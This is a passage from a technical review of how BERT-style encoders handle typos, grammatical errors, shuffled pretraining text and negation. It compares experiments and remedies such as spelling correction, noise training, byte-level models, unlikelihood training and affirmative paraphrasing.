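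Misplaced adverbs did the least damage and were also the hardest errors to detect in the models' internal vectors. Yin and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to separate correct sentences from sentences with an error. Averaged over the error types, probes on the best layers reached 87.8% for BERT and 90.4% for RoBERTa, compared with about 65% for the vectors that enter the first layer. BERT's middle layers, 7 to 9 of 12, were best for detecting errors overall, while its higher layers were better for locating errors in verbs. RoBERTa did best in layers 10 and 11.

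The probes were trained only to detect whether a sentence contained an error, but the two words they weighted most heavily included the faulty one in about 80% of cases. Grammatical errors also change BERT's predictions for masked words. When "this group of people" became "these group of people", the probability of "group" fell by 0.41. The pretrained network is therefore sensitive to bad grammar, so a fine-tuned classifier that keeps its answer despite a wrong article is behaving correctly.

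### Tokenizer, training text or objective?

The best evidence against the tokenizer comes from experiments that change it and keep most other things fixed. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri and colleagues (2020) trained two medical encoders on the same text, using BERT's two training tasks. One used word pieces, and the other built a single vector for each word from its letters. On correctly spelled medical inference questions, the two models scored less than one point apart. When 40% of the words in the test questions had a typo, the letter-based model scored about five points higher.

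*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares the effects of replaced characters and deleted words on how well sentence vectors match human similarity ratings. Nine sentence encoders kept 87–89% of their normal score when a program deleted 10% of the words, but only 51–63% when it replaced 10% of the characters. These rates aren't equivalent, because replacing 10% of the characters affects far more than 10% of the words. The difference per edit is smaller but remains, with a wrong character altering about three tokens and a deleted word between one and two.

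Encoders that shared a tokenizer also responded more similarly to character noise. The variation between models was 14.2% across all nine, but 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that each used one tokenizer. Splitting words into fragments still accounts for only part of the damage. For the same number of altered pieces, deleting a word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as a typo did, which suggests that encoders recover some of a misspelled word from its fragments.

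The evidence that training text matters is less direct. RoBERTa withstood grammatical errors better than BERT, and Yin and colleagues suspected that its larger training set was the reason, but RoBERTa also has a different tokenizer and training schedule. Stronger evidence is that further training on misspelled text makes an encoder more robust even though its tokenizer stays the same. Too little training on typos must therefore be part of the problem.

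The evidence that masked language modelling itself makes models handle noise badly is weak. Tao and colleagues tested eight encoders from six kinds of pretraining, and their responses to noise varied widely. They then gave all eight the same contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The variation fell from 14.3% to 2.8% under word deletion and from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise. So the training objective affects how a model responds to noise. But the experiment doesn't show that masking is the harmful objective, and masked training never requires a model to produce a vector for a whole sentence. Masked training also rewards a model for decoding misspellings that are common in its training text.

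### Correcting the spelling first

One remedy is to correct the text before it reaches the encoder. Pruthi and colleagues put a small network before BERT to read the whole sentence and predict the intended word at each position. When the network doesn't recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second network with a larger vocabulary, or replace the word with "a". They compared these options with an ordinary spell checker and with extra training on misspelled reviews, searching for new damaging typos to test each system.

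| System | No typos | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Trained on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Trained on chosen typos | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

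Replacing unknown words with "a" corrects fewer words than using the second network, but it works because it leaves an attacker with fewer options. If fifty misspellings of a word all become "a", BERT receives one new input instead of fifty, so the attacker is less likely to find a misspelling that flips the label.

The corrector lowered accuracy on correctly spelled text by two points on film reviews. In a smaller test on 200 pairs of possible paraphrases, accuracy fell five points, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector altered names that had been spelled correctly. *CharBERT* (2020) also reports that a corrector from this work made mistakes on normal words, which significantly lowered BERT's scores on clean text.

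Correction may also be unnecessary. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), correction made no difference when BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, classified 103 abstracts with mild text-extraction errors. That sample is small. Abstracts also repeat their subject many times, so a few damaged words matter less than in a short question.

### Training on misspelled text

Yin and colleagues found that extra training helps a great deal, although it appears to help very little in Pruthi and colleagues' table. After Yin and colleagues added a small number of examples with chosen grammatical errors to the training data, BERT's accuracy on damaged paraphrase questions rose from 46% to 82%, with almost no loss on normal ones.

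The difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Yin and colleagues report a retrained model's score on a corrupted test set, and don't mention a new search for errors that would fool that model. Pruthi and colleagues ran a new search each time, and found that their retrained models failed on typos in words that hadn't been misspelled in training. Training on noise can prepare a model for common errors and still leave it vulnerable to many others that an attacker could find.

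Training a model on one kind of noise only partly prepares it for other kinds. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT-base encoders on sentence pairs. For one encoder, they replaced half the matching pairs with pairs made up of a sentence and its misspelled copy. With 10% of characters wrong, that encoder kept 59% of its normal score, compared with 52% for the other. The gain applied only to character noise. Training on a mixture of wrong characters, keyboard slips and missing words slowed the decline under character noise just as well and preserved the encoder's robustness to missing words. A developer who doesn't know which errors to expect is therefore better off training on several kinds.

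### Encoders that read characters or bytes

An encoder that reads single characters has no word pieces for a typo to break up. *CANINE* (2021) describes such a model, which was trained by masked language modelling on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Tao and colleagues gave it the same contrastive training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which use word pieces. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score, while the other three kept 49–55%. All four handled missing words about equally well.

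*ByT5* (2021) processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. The model has a part that generates text as well as an encoder, but like masked language models, it learned by filling in missing stretches of text. The table compares it with mT5, a similar model of equal size that uses word pieces. It shows how many points each model lost on a multilingual inference test when the noise appeared only in the test and when training also included it.

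| Damage | mT5, noise in test only | ByT5, noise in test only | mT5, trained on noise | ByT5, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character in ten missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| rANdOm CapITaLs | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| S P A C E D capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |

Reading bytes helped in every row, though ByT5 still lost a lot on kinds of damage it hadn't seen in training. Its advantage was largest after training on random capitals, when it lost almost nothing and mT5 did even worse than before. *MANTa* (2022) casts doubt on the advantage with unseen noise. When it tested missing, added and replaced bytes, ByT5 and the piece-based T5 did about equally well on noise that was new to them, and their results differed only after training on it.

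In Pruthi and colleagues' tests of older networks, a single typo chosen by an attacker cut the accuracy of a network that read only characters from 70.3% to 32.6%, and that of one that read whole words from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-based network replaces every unknown string with the same placeholder, so an attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try than with a character-based network, where every typo produces a new one.

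These models also cost more to run or train:

| Model | Cost compared with a similar model that uses word pieces |
|---|---|
| CharacterBERT | 55 hours of pretraining instead of 26.5; fine-tuning about 19% slower; no slower in use |
| CANINE | Pretraining about 30% slower; worse at finding names unless it gets extra features |
| ByT5 | Pretraining about 25% slower; 6 to 9 times slower at classifying sentence pairs |

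CANINE greatly reduces computation by merging every four characters into one position before its main layers. A plain character version of BERT was ten times slower to pretrain than the ordinary one and scored lower at finding relevant passages (59.5 against 63.2). Speed is a major reason people still use encoders, so it is hard to persuade them to use a model several times slower, even if it handles typos better.

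### Typos in search queries

A typo can do the most damage in a short text, where other words can't make up for the lost one. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) misspelled one keyword in each search query and measured how much the rankings worsened. On MS MARCO, whose queries average six words, the encoder Contriever lost about 42% of its score, and BGE-M3, also an encoder, lost about 17%. Among retrievers built on generative models, the general-purpose ones lost 6–12%, while two specialised for reasoning lost about 27%.

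The gap between the two encoders is wider than the gap between BGE-M3 and the best of the newer retrievers, so fragility to typos isn't a fixed property of encoders. Contriever also shows both kinds of fault. On another set of queries, NQ, a typo lowered its score by about 24%, while swapping two words lowered it by about 3%, so robustness to reordered words evidently doesn't protect against misspelled ones. In one of the swapped queries, "who plays the doc in back to the future" became "who back the doc in plays to the future". Keeping the same results is probably right in that case, since the words still identify one film.

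### When a spelling change matters

Making a model ignore spelling can also make it miss real differences between words. Pruthi and colleagues' corrector represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation, so with the "a" option such swaps don't lower the system's accuracy. But "causal" and "casual" also have the same representation. The corrector can sometimes use the rest of the sentence to tell such words apart, but "a causal relationship" and "a casual relationship" are both normal English. If the surrounding words are the same, the corrector has to give the same output for both, and at least one will be wrong.

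A spelling corrector can also hide ambiguity about negation. In "the dog is noe in the garden", the typo is one letter away from both "not" and "now". If the corrector picks one, the classifier answers as if the original sentence had been clear. Pruthi and colleagues did not attack words of fewer than four letters, so their accuracy figures don't cover misspellings of "not".

Training an encoder to tolerate missing words conflicts more directly with handling negation. Tao and colleagues' program deletes every word with equal probability, including "not". An encoder trained to match each sentence with its damaged copy will sometimes learn to give "the dog is not in the garden" and "the dog is in the garden" the same vector. Developers could avoid this by protecting negation cues from deletion and testing the encoder on pairs of small edits, where one is a harmless typo and the other reverses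 the meaning.

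## Experiments that change the pretraining text

BERT and RoBERTa differ in tokenizer, training text and schedule, so comparing them rarely shows which difference caused a result. Researchers can better identify the cause by training the same network on altered text. For example, if BERT ignores "not" because negation is rare in its training text, training it on a corpus full of negation should fix this.

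### Half the sentences negative

Kassner and Schütze trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". Every sentence had the form "x is good" or "x is not bad", and the two forms were equally common. The subjects formed ten groups, and all members of a group had the same properties.

The training text contained every true sentence about 70% of the subjects. For each remaining subject, it contained only the affirmative sentences or only the negative ones, and the missing sentences became the test. That makes about 4,000 true sentences, 600 of them in the test. BERT could have inferred "x is not bad" from "x is good", or from the sentences about the rest of x's group.

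BERT recalled 90% of the training sentences, affirmative and negative alike, but got only 20% of the test sentences right. Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned it to label whole sentences as true or false, and it labelled every test sentence correctly.

The rarity of negation therefore can't fully explain the failure. Half the text was negative and BERT went through it at least 2,000 times, yet it couldn't carry a fact over from one form to the other. But the text never stated the test facts in the form BERT needed, so the rarity of each negated fact may matter even where "not" itself is common.

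The 20% accuracy is odd because half the adjectives are correct for any given blank, so picking one at random would give 50%. It also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which reports that test accuracy levelled off at about 50%. An accuracy of 20% would mean that BERT was systematically wrong, perhaps because it completed "x is not ___" with adjectives it had seen in "x is ___". That would fit Kassner and Schütze's idea that the network copies from the most similar training sentence, but the support is weak because the reported figures conflict.

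The masked objective may not have been the only obstacle, despite the perfect score after fine-tuning. The pretraining text contained only true sentences, so it gave no direct evidence that "x is not good" was false. The fine-tuning data included false sentences, made by adding or removing "not" and labelled as false. Fine-tuning was also an easier task, with only two possible answers.

The artificial language was also tiny, with a vocabulary of 349 pieces and a single sentence pattern. BERT had no other text from which to learn what "not" does. Wu and colleagues' masked model learned to use "not" in logical formulas, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of artificial language.

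### Learning opposites

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, repeated the test with 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. For half the relations, the text followed a rule of the form "if Jupiter is big, then Jupiter is not small". BERT got 99.98% of the training facts and 20.5% of the test facts right. Guessing among so many attributes would score close to zero, so this time the test score means that BERT had learned something.

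Cutting the number of attributes to 125 raised the test score to 91%. The number of facts stayed the same, so each pair of opposites appeared about eight times as often. Frequency therefore does help, at least for the particular words that "not" connects.

BERT had learned which attributes were opposites. The researchers added attributes that had no opposite and randomly stated them with or without "not". They then inserted or removed "not" in these statements. BERT accepted both versions in 38% of cases, and the researchers concluded that it had no general concept of negation.

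That conclusion may be a little harsh, because the only sign that the two versions excluded each other was that they didn't appear together. The researchers made a similar allowance when BERT treated every relation as symmetric, as marriage is, because the text contained no evidence against this. But when they added relations that clearly ran one way, BERT recognised only 15% of the unseen cases as one-way. It seems to generalise too broadly even when the text includes counterexamples.

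In another of their experiments, rarity mattered more. They trained a deliberately small, one-layer BERT on 800,000 random facts that each appeared between 1 and 100 times. It recalled about 80% of the most frequent facts and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. Facts that fitted a pattern shared by similar entities needed to appear only once. A model may therefore fail to learn a negated fact that appears a few times unless similar sentences support it, and the most similar ones are often affirmative. Full-sized BERT can store much more, so the threshold of 15 doesn't apply to it.

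### RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences

Koustuv Sinha led the study that gave RoBERTa 100 scrambled versions of each sentence pair, and then turned to scrambling the pretraining text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base on BERT's 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that no word kept its place. For other versions, they shuffled groups of two, three or four words and left each group intact.

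Two further models served as comparisons. One was trained on normal sentences but had no position vectors, so it couldn't detect word order. The other was trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which removed any information about which words occur together. All the models were then fine-tuned on normal text. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases when they use nearly the same words in different orders. CoLA tests grammaticality and is scored with a correlation, on which guessing scores zero.

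| Pretraining | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 91.3% | 86.1% | 92.5% | 73.6% | 94.5% | 0.52 |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 91.4% | 83.8% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 94.3% | 0.35 |
| Single words shuffled | 91.0% | 82.6% | 89.1% | 68.5% | 89.7% | 0.31 |
| Normal sentences, no position vectors | 87.8% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 54.8% | 57.2% | 0.02 |
| Random words | 85.6% | 71.9% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.01 |
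| No pretraining | 81.5% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 0.08 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words in every pretraining sentence lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, while pretraining on random words lowered it by 18. Shuffled text gave between 72% and 98% of the improvement that normal text gave over a network with no pretraining. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked pretraining succeeds mostly because it captures which words occur together.

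The biggest loss is on CoLA, but it is also the least reliable. The normal model's score had a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs. A new model trained on text shuffled again with different random settings scored 0.50, almost the same as the normal one.

Tests without fine-tuning give much clearer evidence of harm. In one, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject, as in "the dogs near the garden ___". The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the model pretrained on shuffled text 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set, built from minimal pairs, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. On a third, in which random words replace the original ones, the scores were nearly equal (68.7% and 68.1%), but they varied by more than ten points between runs.

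The shuffled model's vectors also contained much less information about whether text was malformed. A probe for detecting two swapped neighbouring words was right 81.8% of the time on the normal model's vectors and 58.4% on the shuffled model's, hardly better than the 57.4% for random words. The sensitivity to scrambling that probes find in ordinary encoders therefore comes largely from pretraining on text in its normal order.

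#### Relearning order during fine-tuning

A small drop in score after fine-tuning could mean that a task doesn't require word order, or that the model learns the word order it needs from the labelled examples. To distinguish these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data. All scores below are for unshuffled test sentences.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS |
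|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1% | 92.5% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 83.0% | 89.3% | 57.9% | 72.0% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 82.6% | 89.1% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.9% | 87.8% | 65.7% | 73.3% |

Both explanations hold, but for different tasks. QNLI hardly needs word order, since a model that never saw a sentence in order during pretraining or fine-tuning still reached 87.8%. PAWS does need word order, and the model with shuffled pretraining gained 16 points on it when its fine-tuning examples were in normal order, so it must have learned to use order from those examples.

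However, models need examples to relearn word order. When the researchers measured how efficiently the models learned from small amounts of labelled data, normal pretraining had an advantage on every task, and a large one on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. For a developer with a few hundred examples, pretraining without word order would hurt performance more than the averages suggest.

### What the shuffling left in place

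Ravishankar, Abdou, Kulmizev and Søgaard replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They accepted the scores but argued that the shuffled text still contained information about order.

Most of what the shuffled model learned about word order came from the fact that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. RoBERTa splits "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", which stay together in the right order wherever the word lands. The network can therefore learn that neighbouring positions belong together, which helps when it later reads normal sentences. In the shuffled model, attention favoured adjacent pieces from the first layer on, while in the model without position vectors it was spread more evenly.

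A random shuffle also leaves some original neighbours side by side, on average about one pair per sentence, whatever the sentence's length. That is about a quarter of the pairs in a five-word sentence and about a twentieth in a twenty-word one.

A subtler leak comes from sentence length. Short and long sentences use somewhat different words ("thank" often occurs in "thank you"), and only long sentences have a twentieth position, so even in shuffled text a position carries a little information about which words are likely there. Ravishankar and colleagues checked this with very small models. The position vectors showed a pattern when they drew words from separate distributions for short and long sentences, but not when they drew words at random from the whole corpus.

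They then tested the full-sized models with a probe that receives the vectors of two words from a normal sentence and predicts which came first. The probe was right 80–82% of the time for the normal model, 65–72% for the shuffled one and 50–53% for the one without position vectors. So the shuffled model passes on information about position. But a network that only copied its position vectors from layer to layer would pass this test too, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned any grammar. The reply also doesn't establish how much the leaks raised the benchmark scores, since the models trained on text shuffled after splitting were too small to fine-tune.

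Sinha and colleagues' program used the same random seed for every sentence, so it reordered the words of all sentences of the same length in the same way. They worried that a network might also have learned to undo this reordering. Varying the seed made little difference, except on CoLA.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that left-to-right models learn text rearranged by a fixed rule more easily than randomly shuffled text. For GPT-2, perplexity was 58% higher than on normal text with the fixed rule and 84% higher with random shuffling. Among the newer Qwen2.5 models, the increase in perplexity for the fixed rule fell from 22% to 17% as size grew from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, but for random shuffling it rose from 34% to 39%. The Qwen models were trained on normal text first and on the altered text only in fine-tuning. Even so, it seems that greater size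 helps a model learn a rule but can't restore information that random shuffling has removed.

### Tasks that fine-tuning can't rescue

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned Sinha's models on harder tests. One type presents a sentence such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" and asks who "he" is. The words around "he" fit either name, so a model has to work out who did the explaining. The table gives F1 for ReCoRD, CommitmentBank and MultiRC, and accuracy for the other tests.

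| Test | Normal | Words shuffled | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD, reading comprehension | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Winograd schemas, pronouns | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CommitmentBank, embedded claims | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande, pronouns | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC, word senses | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
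| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

Shuffled pretraining lowered scores on the first six tests by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 in the earlier study. The drop on WinoGrande was 7.2 points, which is over half of the normal model's lead over chance, since guessing scores 50%. On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the model without position vectors.

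ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, and both are among the tests with large losses. The small losses on the older benchmarks therefore partly reflect how easy those benchmarks are. But COPA and MultiRC are exceptions among the newer tests, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how much a task depends on order.

Models seem to learn factual associations well even from shuffled text. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) gave the same models analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA" and found only slight differences between pretraining on normal and shuffled text. Knowing only that "Beijing" and "China" often occur together could be enough to make a good guess at such analogies.

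### Hiding more words

The model without position vectors did far worse than the models trained on shuffled text, although it had read normal text. This was partly because it still couldn't detect word order during fine-tuning. But that can't fully explain its 63.4% on MNLI, since a model given shuffled text in both pretraining and fine-tuning reached 79.9%. The model without position vectors also predicted normal text worse than the model trained on random words, so its pretraining had apparently failed. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports the same failure in masked models, whereas left-to-right models trained well without position vectors.

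The likely reason is that, without positions, the network can't tell one MASK token from another. They all enter as the same vector, so it has to predict the same probabilities for each of them, and a full-length passage of 512 tokens has about 60. This makes the model a poor stand-in for one that reads normally but ignores order.

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, measured how the value of order changes with the number of blanks. They used an artificial language with a known grammar, which let them calculate the true probability of each completion y for a damaged sentence, both with its remaining words in order and with their order removed. The gap between the two is

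D = Σ p(y | ordered) log [ p(y | ordered) / p(y | unordered) ]

This gap measures how much a perfect predictor gains from knowing the word order, just as the earlier calculation measured how much it gains from noticing "not". With one word hidden, the gap was small, and a BERT without position vectors did about as well as a normal one. The gap grew as more words were hidden. The normal BERT stayed close to the ordered probabilities, while the BERT without position vectors matched them less closely.

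Learning word order helps a network predict masked tokens, and how much it helps depends on the masking rate. The size of this benefit in English is uncertain, because the artificial language had a fixed word order and real languages are more flexible.

Lasri and colleagues suggested that heavier masking might lead models to learn more structure, citing evidence that it improves results. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, had found that a model the size of BERT-large did better on most tasks with 40% of its pretraining text hidden than with the usual 15%. Its F1 on the SQuAD question-answering test rose from 88.0 to 89.8. Even with 80% hidden, which leaves fragments like "We high models", the model kept about 95% of its performance after fine-tuning.

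But those gains probably don't come from a better grasp of structure. On BLiMP, the set of grammatical minimal pairs, models did about equally well on most kinds of grammar at masking rates between 15% and 60%, and did worse on some kinds that involve distant words as the rate rose. Wettig and colleagues also varied the share of words hidden and the share predicted separately. With 40% predicted, the model scored 86.9% on MNLI when only 5% were hidden, compared with 84.5% when 40% were hidden. Predicting more words improved results even though hiding more worsened them, so heavier masking seems to work because the model gets more practice from each passage.

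### Needing, learning and using word order

A masked model can be a useful starting point for many classifiers even if its pretraining text lacks normal word order, provided it has position vectors and the developer has plenty of labelled examples. It does need normal order for verb agreement, spotting swapped words and most of the harder tests. The exchange between the two groups did not overturn either finding, but it also did not settle how well a full-sized model would do if its training text contained no information about order at all.

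Masked models trained on normal text learn its order and rely on it. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), scrambling the context removed 91–98% of two multilingual masked models' accuracy at predicting hidden words, across five languages. But in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, an unordered set of recent words gave GPT-2 almost as much information about the next word as the same words in order. A network trained only on ordered text can fail badly on scrambled text even when the words themselves would be enough for a good guess, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that order carries nearly all the information.

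Normal pretraining also makes the fine-tuned classifier more sensitive to scrambling. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned a normal and a shuffled model on ordinary MNLI examples and tested both on scrambled ones. The normal model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 68.1%, while the shuffled model's fell only from 82.6% to 76.7%. The normal model's larger drop is evidence against the idea that masked pretraining on normal text teaches networks to ignore word order. Its remaining tolerance for scrambled sentences more likely comes from tasks that seldom require word order and from fine-tuning that never trains a classifier to reject nonsense.

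## Further training and other remedies for negation

Training an encoder from scratch on different text takes a lot of compute, so most attempts to fix negation start from a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa. Researchers train the model further on a task that involves negation, or they change the input so that less depends on the word "not". Nearly all report gains, but the apparent size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

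### Penalising the word that "not" rules out

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT-base to avoid words that make a negated sentence false. A program took sentences from Wikipedia, parsed their grammar and negated them by rule. One training input was "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___". If the first sentence is true, "soul" makes the second one false, so the training program penalised the probability p that BERT gave to "soul":

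L = −log(1 − p)

Unlikelihood training penalizes a model for assigning probability p to a word that should not fill the blank. The loss, −log(1 − p), is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1, so the penalty falls mostly on confident mistakes. It doesn't specify which word should fill the blank instead.

The first sentence is included because most Wikipedia sentences don't show on their own whether their negation is false. Without it, the error rate on the largest set of test facts stayed at about 21%.

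Penalising words could also damage BERT's ordinary predictions. To prevent this, the researchers added pairs in which the second sentence simply repeated the first, along with normal Wikipedia text. On these, a second loss term compared the new probabilities with those of the original BERT:

D = Σ p_old(w) log [ p_old(w) / p_new(w) ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when nothing has changed. Hosseini and colleagues called the resulting model BERTNOT and tested it on the negated LAMA questions. The table shows how often the top answer was the word that would be correct without "not", so lower is better.

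| Questions | BERT-base | Preserving term only | BERTNOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded quiz questions | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Common sense | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Wikidata facts | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Births and deaths | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

BERTNOT's accuracy on the original questions stayed within half a point of BERT's. On the quiz and common-sense questions, over half of the improvement appeared without the unlikelihood loss, though on the small quiz set this amounts to about 11 questions. On the other two sets, only the unlikelihood loss helped.

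The method did not work as well on BERT-large. With the same learning rate, its errors rose slightly on all four sets. A rate ten times higher lowered them a little, but also cut accuracy on the original quiz questions from 16.8% to 11.6%. The researchers had to use smaller batches for this model and said the settings needed more work.

After fine-tuning for inference, BERTNOT scored 74.5% on the negated RTE pairs from Hossain and colleagues, compared with 65.5% for BERT. Both scored below the 78.9% that always answering "no entailment" would achieve. On the negated SNLI and MNLI pairs, BERTNOT beat BERT by only 1.8 and 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on such large datasets had erased what BERTNOT had learned, but mixing unlikelihood examples into the MNLI training didn't help.

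### Does avoiding a word amount to understanding?

BERT gave "Apple" a probability of about 0.17 both in "iOS is developed by ___" and in "iOS is not developed by ___". BERTNOT gave it the same probability in the first sentence but only about 0.05 in the second, where its top answer was "Microsoft". For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", BERT's top answer was "Paris", while BERTNOT's was "vain", which completes an English idiom.

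A model could produce these answers with a crude rule, such as avoiding the word it would rank first if the "not" were removed. This rule requires no judgement about whether the completed sentence is true. It would fail when two negations cancel out, or when the negation applies to someone else, as in the controls of the Self-Contained Negation Test Set. The tests of BERTNOT didn't cover such cases.

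*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* points out that a model could reach a zero error rate on negated LAMA by answering negated questions at random. BERTNOT kept its accuracy on the original questions, so it isn't guessing on everything and does respond to "not". But Singh and colleagues' truth probes gave much the same results for BERTNOT as for ordinary encoders. The extra training seems to have changed BERT's word predictions more than its representation of negated facts.

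The training data also treats every negation as an exact opposite. In one of the researchers' examples, "The latter may occur implicitly" becomes "The latter may not occur implicitly". Both sentences can be true, but the loss penalises the model for completing the second consistently with the first.

### Training on dictionary definitions

Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, blamed the training objective. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, as "boy" and "girl" do, so a model that learns from context may give them similar vectors. The same applies to a sentence and its negation.

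Their remedy is meaning-matching, a task in which the model decides whether a word and a definition belong together. The researchers collected about 150,000 definitions and paired each word with ten wrong definitions, repeating the correct pairs so that both labels were equally common. They then tested the models on 3,360 negated common-sense questions. The share of top answers that the negation ruled out fell from 15.7% to 6.6% for RoBERTa-large, but only from 13.3% to 11.4% for BERT-large.

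Meaning-matching doesn't train the layer that turns vectors into word predictions, so the researchers attached the original layer to the retrained encoder. A poor fit between the two could remove right and wrong answers alike, and the main results don't include accuracy on the affirmative questions. At least some predictions were sensible. For example, RoBERTa-large originally gave "demand" as an antonym of "demand", but gave "supply" after the training.

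After the training, a probe on RoBERTa-large's frozen vectors distinguished synonyms from antonyms with 86% accuracy, up from 69%. The smallest models gained little or got worse, apparently because the new task overwrote what they had learned earlier.

For negation, though, the results are weak evidence about whether the objective is at fault. Jang and colleagues suggested that the method helps because many definitions contain negations, such as "not able to". If so, the benefit may come from the text, which would fit both a shortage of negation in pretraining and a flaw in the objective.

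### Masking the negation cue

Ordinary masking hides only about 15% of the "not"s in a text. In *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) hid every negation cue. They continued RoBERTa's training on 1.4 million sentences with negation, half from Wikipedia and half from descriptions of clinical trials. They replaced each cue with the placeholder CUE, and randomly chosen other words with the usual MASK. "No serious complications such as hypertension" might become "CUE serious complications such as MASK".

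The resulting model got better at finding cues and their scope. The table gives average F1 when the researchers fine-tuned and tested on the same annotated corpus, and when they tested on a different one.

| Task | Same collection, before | Same collection, after | Other collections, before | Other collections, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cues | 90.6 | 91.9 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| Finding scope | 90.6 | 92.2 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

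In a separate comparison on biomedical abstracts, the extra text and the special masking each helped, and using them together helped most. But these tests only require a model to mark words, and a model can mark "not" and its scope correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the sentence.

The training task doesn't require such conclusions either. CUE always stands for a negation, so the model only has to predict which one, such as "no" or "without", and not whether the sentence should be negative.

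### Adding a paraphrase without negation

Another approach keeps the encoder's pretraining unchanged and adds a sentence to the input that restates the negated one without negation. For "The lot has not been vacant", the added sentence could be "The lot has been occupied". Hossain and Blanco (2022), in *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding*, used translation to collect 153,000 such pairs automatically and reported gains in inference and sentiment analysis.

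*Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2024) tested the idea on CondaQA, the question-answering benchmark with edited passages. Rezaei and Blanco used T5, a model that generates text, to paraphrase the negated sentence in affirmative terms, and added the paraphrase after the passage and question. They used two versions of T5. One was trained on Hossain and Blanco's pairs. The other was a general paraphraser that generated five paraphrases, and a program selected the first one without a negation.

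| Added to RoBERTa-large's input | CondaQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% |
| The negated sentence again | 65.2% |
| Any paraphrase, with or without negation | 65.7% |
| Affirmative paraphrase, general paraphraser | 66.4% |
| Affirmative paraphrase, trained on the pairs | 67.1% |
| Both affirmative paraphrases | 65.6% |

Repeating the negated sentence barely helped, so most of the gain doesn't come from directing the model to the right part of the passage. The best result was a gain of 2.2 points, of which ordinary paraphrases account for 0.8. The general paraphraser's affirmative versions gained 0.7 points more than its ordinary ones, or about 50 of the 7,240 test questions.

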